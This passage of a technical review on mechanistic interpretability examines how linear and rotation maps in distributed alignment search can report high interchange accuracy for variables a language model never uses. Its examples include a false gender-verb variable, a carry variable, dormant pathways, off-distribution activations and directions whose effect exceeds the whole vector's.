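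## Linear maps that find variables the network does not use

Linear maps have been more reliable than RevNets so far, but a linear map doesn't guarantee that a high IIA is trustworthy. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions of a layer into a variable that the network never computes. One is a separating direction, which distinguishes inputs by some property. The other is a steering direction, which changes the output when an intervention moves the activations along it. The map measures the difference between source and base along the separating direction and adds it along the steering direction.

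### An inert neuron that seems to control the verb

Suppose a language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", and uses "are" only for plural subjects. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it never changes the model's output. A linear map can still make it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb.

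Two coordinates are enough to show how: n, the activation along the direction that controls the verb, and g, the activation of the new neuron. The verb is "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. The man gives (n, g) = (−1, −1) and the woman gives (−1, 1).

A general invertible matrix can use g and n − g as its new coordinates. Copying g from the woman to the man while keeping the man's n − g gives (1, 1), and the model outputs "are". A rotation must measure the difference and add it along the same direction, so it can add at most half of the difference in g to n, which happens when that direction is halfway between the two axes. This moves the man to (0, 0), on the border between the two verbs. If the values of g were −2 and 2, the rotation would also produce "are". A rotation therefore needs a large difference along the separating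 direction, whereas a general matrix can amplify a small one.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix exists under fairly mild conditions. Let k be the shift along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the separating direction. The swap works if

M/D < k < m/s.

Here D is the smallest difference between inputs of different genders, and s is the largest difference between inputs of the same gender. M is a shift large enough to change any output, and m is a shift too small to change any output. If k is too small, swaps between genders have no effect, and if k is too large, swaps within a gender also change the verb. A similar theorem covers rotations, with stricter conditions.

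As with untrained networks, checking ordinary accuracy would reveal that this variable is false, no matter how well the swaps between genders worked, because the gender algorithm predicts "are" for a woman while the model outputs "is".

### Gender and number in trained models

The extra neuron is unnecessary in real models, which already have directions that separate subjects by gender. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects and tested them on 50 other pairs, intervening at the subject's last token in Pythia-1B. They compared rotations with a larger class they call rotation+linear. These maps rotate the whole vector, stretch or squeeze the plane of the first two coordinates, and then swap the first coordinate. The stretching adds only three parameters to the rotation.

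Several continuations of each sentence are grammatical, so the researchers measured the change in the log odds of plural and singular verbs instead of IIA. The rotation+linear maps had strong effects across layers, peaking at layer 4. Rotations had weaker and less consistent effects. The next table gives the results for two other models, each at its best layer.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation+linear |
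|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 2.53 (layer 1) | 2.46 (layer 1) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (layer 4) | 2.83 (layer 11) |

An effect of 2.53 multiplies the odds by about 13. For comparison, a rotation+linear map for genuine number agreement reached 4.3 in Pythia-1B.

The extra freedom of rotation+linear maps helped in 26 of Qwen2's 28 layers, but in GPT2-medium rotations did better in most layers. At layer 14 of GPT2-medium, for instance, the rotation scored 2.31 and the rotation+linear map 1.08. Every rotation is also a rotation+linear map, so the lower score means the search missed a better map. The GPT2-medium results also mean that restricting maps to rotations doesn't prevent them from finding variables the network does not use.

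To see how the maps worked, Sutter and colleagues moved test prompts to points across the plane of the first two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For the gender variable, masculine and feminine prompts separated along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. All these prompts lay in a zone where the output stayed the same. For genuine number agreement, singular prompts lay in the zone for singular verbs and plural prompts in the one for plural verbs.

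### Carrying a one

Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so that false variable is unlikely to mislead anyone. The carry variable in two-digit addition is more worrying, because Mueller and colleagues had proposed it in their benchmark as something a model might compute. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11. Only the base needs a carry, so copying the source's carry value into the base should change the answer from 91 to 81.

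Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B when base and source were chosen at random. Sutter and colleagues trained rotation+linear maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000 others. The maps reached an intervention accuracy of at least 96.6% at layer 20, at the last token. From this score alone, one might conclude that the model has a carry variable that rotations are slightly too simple to capture.

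Other evidence suggests that the model doesn't use this plane to carry. The plane looked like the one for gender, with problems separated along one diagonal and the answer changing by ten along the other. Removing it from the model's activations lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left accuracy at 99.1% on average. Close to half of random two-digit additions need a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model depended on this plane for carrying. But as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a removed one, so the small drop isn't conclusive.

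They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of ten. These maps were at least 96.6% accurate too, although no sensible algorithm for addition changes the answer by 3 when there is a carry. Since the same class of maps also succeeds with the wrong numbers, the high accuracy of the map for ten is almost no evidence that the network uses that variable. It could still use it.

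The problem occurs in sentiment classification as well as in grammar and arithmetic. Using sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", Sutter and colleagues made the topic (entertainment or food) control whether Llama called the sentiment positive or negative. At layer 22, swapping topics made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

### Swaps through dormant pathways

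The carry result extends an older dispute about whether subspace swaps reveal a network's own mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with three hidden neurons. On input x, the neurons (h₁, h₂, h₃) have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network returns its input. Neuron h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Neuron h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 on every input.

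Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping h₃ gives the correct output, 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5, because the swap uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing the right name, where the variable was whether that name came before or after the other one. They used DAS to find a single direction for this variable at layer 8, once in the hidden neurons of the feed-forward part and once in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. At least three quarters of the directions in the feed-forward neurons can't affect the output, because the next matrix compresses 3,072 numbers into 768. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference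 for the right name and how often it changed the answer. A reduction of 100% means that no preference was left on average.

| Location | What they swapped | Preference removed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Whole vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward | DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward | DAS direction without ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | Whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
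| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction without ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the residual stream, the "ineffective" part of the direction is the part that the three name-copying attention heads can't read. The direction works almost as well with that part removed. In the feed-forward neurons, removing the ineffective part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole vector slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the feed-forward direction an interpretability illusion. They recommend searching in the residual stream and using other experiments to confirm what a direction does.

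Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine variable can include such a direction. Their example is h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network. Removing the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would also count as an illusion by this test.

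The calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and the swap then gives 5. The misleading direction between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction and both shortened vectors lie along it. So the test doesn't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one in this network, which supports the broader objection by Wu and colleagues.

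Wu and colleagues also regard an IIA of about 4% as a failure to find the variable, because GPT-2 chooses the right name more than 90% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components that each remove half of the model's preference for the right name would change the answer together. The two groups also disagree about experiments in which DAS changed a fact the model gave, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction overfits the pair and supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

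However, both groups locate the variable in the same place. Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of 11% in the residual stream before layer 8 and 69% after it. The output of the layer's attention reached 48%, and its feed-forward neurons reached 4%. Makelov and colleagues found a feed-forward direction with an even larger effect after replacing the feed-forward weights with random numbers. This is the strongest evidence against the original feed-forward direction, because random weights can't have learned to store the order of the names.

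Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of parasite features. In a parasite feature, the steering direction can be one that the model uses on ordinary inputs, and the separating direction can matter for other tasks. Parasite features therefore can't be defended on the grounds that genuine variables may include ignored directions. It is difficult to decide when two directions are unrelated, and Sutter and colleagues have no general definition. They suggest it should usually be enough that the properties are independent in the training data, as gender and number are, or that moving along the separating direction doesn't affect where the output changes along the steering direction.

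### Activations outside the normal range

A swap can also mislead by producing activations that the network never produces on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a layer's activations fill a disc of radius 1, with the base at (0, 1) and the source at (1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinates avoid this problem for every swap. Grant and colleagues found this kind of divergence in language models with three common methods, including the version of DAS used on Alpaca.

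Departures are often harmless. If the next weight matrix maps the changed direction to zero, its output stays the same. A network may also use only the sign of a coordinate, so that 0.2 and 3 have the same effect even if one of them never occurs together with the rest of the activations. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim, because a change that would undermine a claim about the individual steps in between can be irrelevant to a claim about which coordinates control the output.

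The misleading cases involve parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three ReLU units that outputs class A when their sum is above zero. Its inputs produce two activation vectors for class A and two for class B, and the third unit is zero for all four. They then added the average difference between the classes to each class B vector. Both vectors then gave the expected output, class A, but one did so only by activating the third unit, which no class A input does.

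An unnatural activation can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues added a class C to the network, which normally predicts C only when a context value exceeds 1. After the intervention, it predicts C when the value exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss the change.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the map's training. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the values the swap should produce, and penalise the map for producing activations far from this average. On Alpaca's price task, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The maps also worked better on classes not seen in training.

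This penalty should work against the false gender variable. Natural activations for a feminine singular subject lie on the singular side of the number direction, so the penalty would oppose a push to the plural side. The penalty is harder to apply to the carry variable because no real problem has 7 + 4 in the ones column and no carry, so there are no natural activations with those values to average. Grant and colleagues also warn that the penalty reduces both harmless and misleading departures from natural activations, and can't rule out that an inactive pathway is involved.

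### When a part has more effect than the whole

Swapping the complete vector at one place is a simpler check because it needs no training. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare this swap with swaps along directions found by DAS, which often change the output more. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector. If one direction has three times the effect of the whole vector, the remaining directions must have a combined effect twice as large as the whole vector's, in the opposite direction.

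This is roughly what happens in Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews. At the last token's final state, changing one DAS direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects, so it selects directions whose influence the rest of the vector normally cancels. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. With the usual objective, DAS also found effects at places in the network where swapping the whole vector had no significant effect.

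This excess may not show up in IIA, which only measures whether the output crosses a threshold. If swapping the whole vector already changes the answer, a direction with three times that effect gets the same score.

The comparison with a complete swap works best when base and source differ only in the variable of interest. The model uses "is" for both "the man" and "the woman", so a complete swap between them should leave the verb unchanged, and a learned direction that produces "are" would be suspicious. In the equality network, a complete swap gives the source's answer, which matches the algorithm only half the time. A good map for V₁ should beat that score, so a higher score isn't suspicious.

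### Checking the shallow layers

The false gender variable has a depth profile similar to the one in the equality network. In GPT2-medium, the rotation's effect was 2.53 at layer 1, 2.31 at layer 14, 0.76 at layer 18 and zero at the last layer. The model never computes this variable, though the decline could easily be mistaken for evidence that it computes the variable early and discards it later. The effect ends because a swap at the subject's token can no longer affect the verb after the last layer.

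A score that falls with depth can therefore mean either that the network loses the variable or that the map can no longer steer the output. To tell which, a researcher has to check the high score in the shallow layer as well as the low score in the deep one.

The high linear IIA in the first layer of the equality network is harder to get from a spurious map than an effect on a verb, because the right output also depends on the base's second pair. A fixed push towards one answer isn't enough, and the swap must change how later layers treat the first pair. But the map could still read V₁ from a direction that the network does not use. Removing the subspace that DAS found would test this. If the network depends on that subspace to compare the items in the first pair, accuracy should fall to about 50%, while removing a random subspace of the same size should usually reduce accuracy less.
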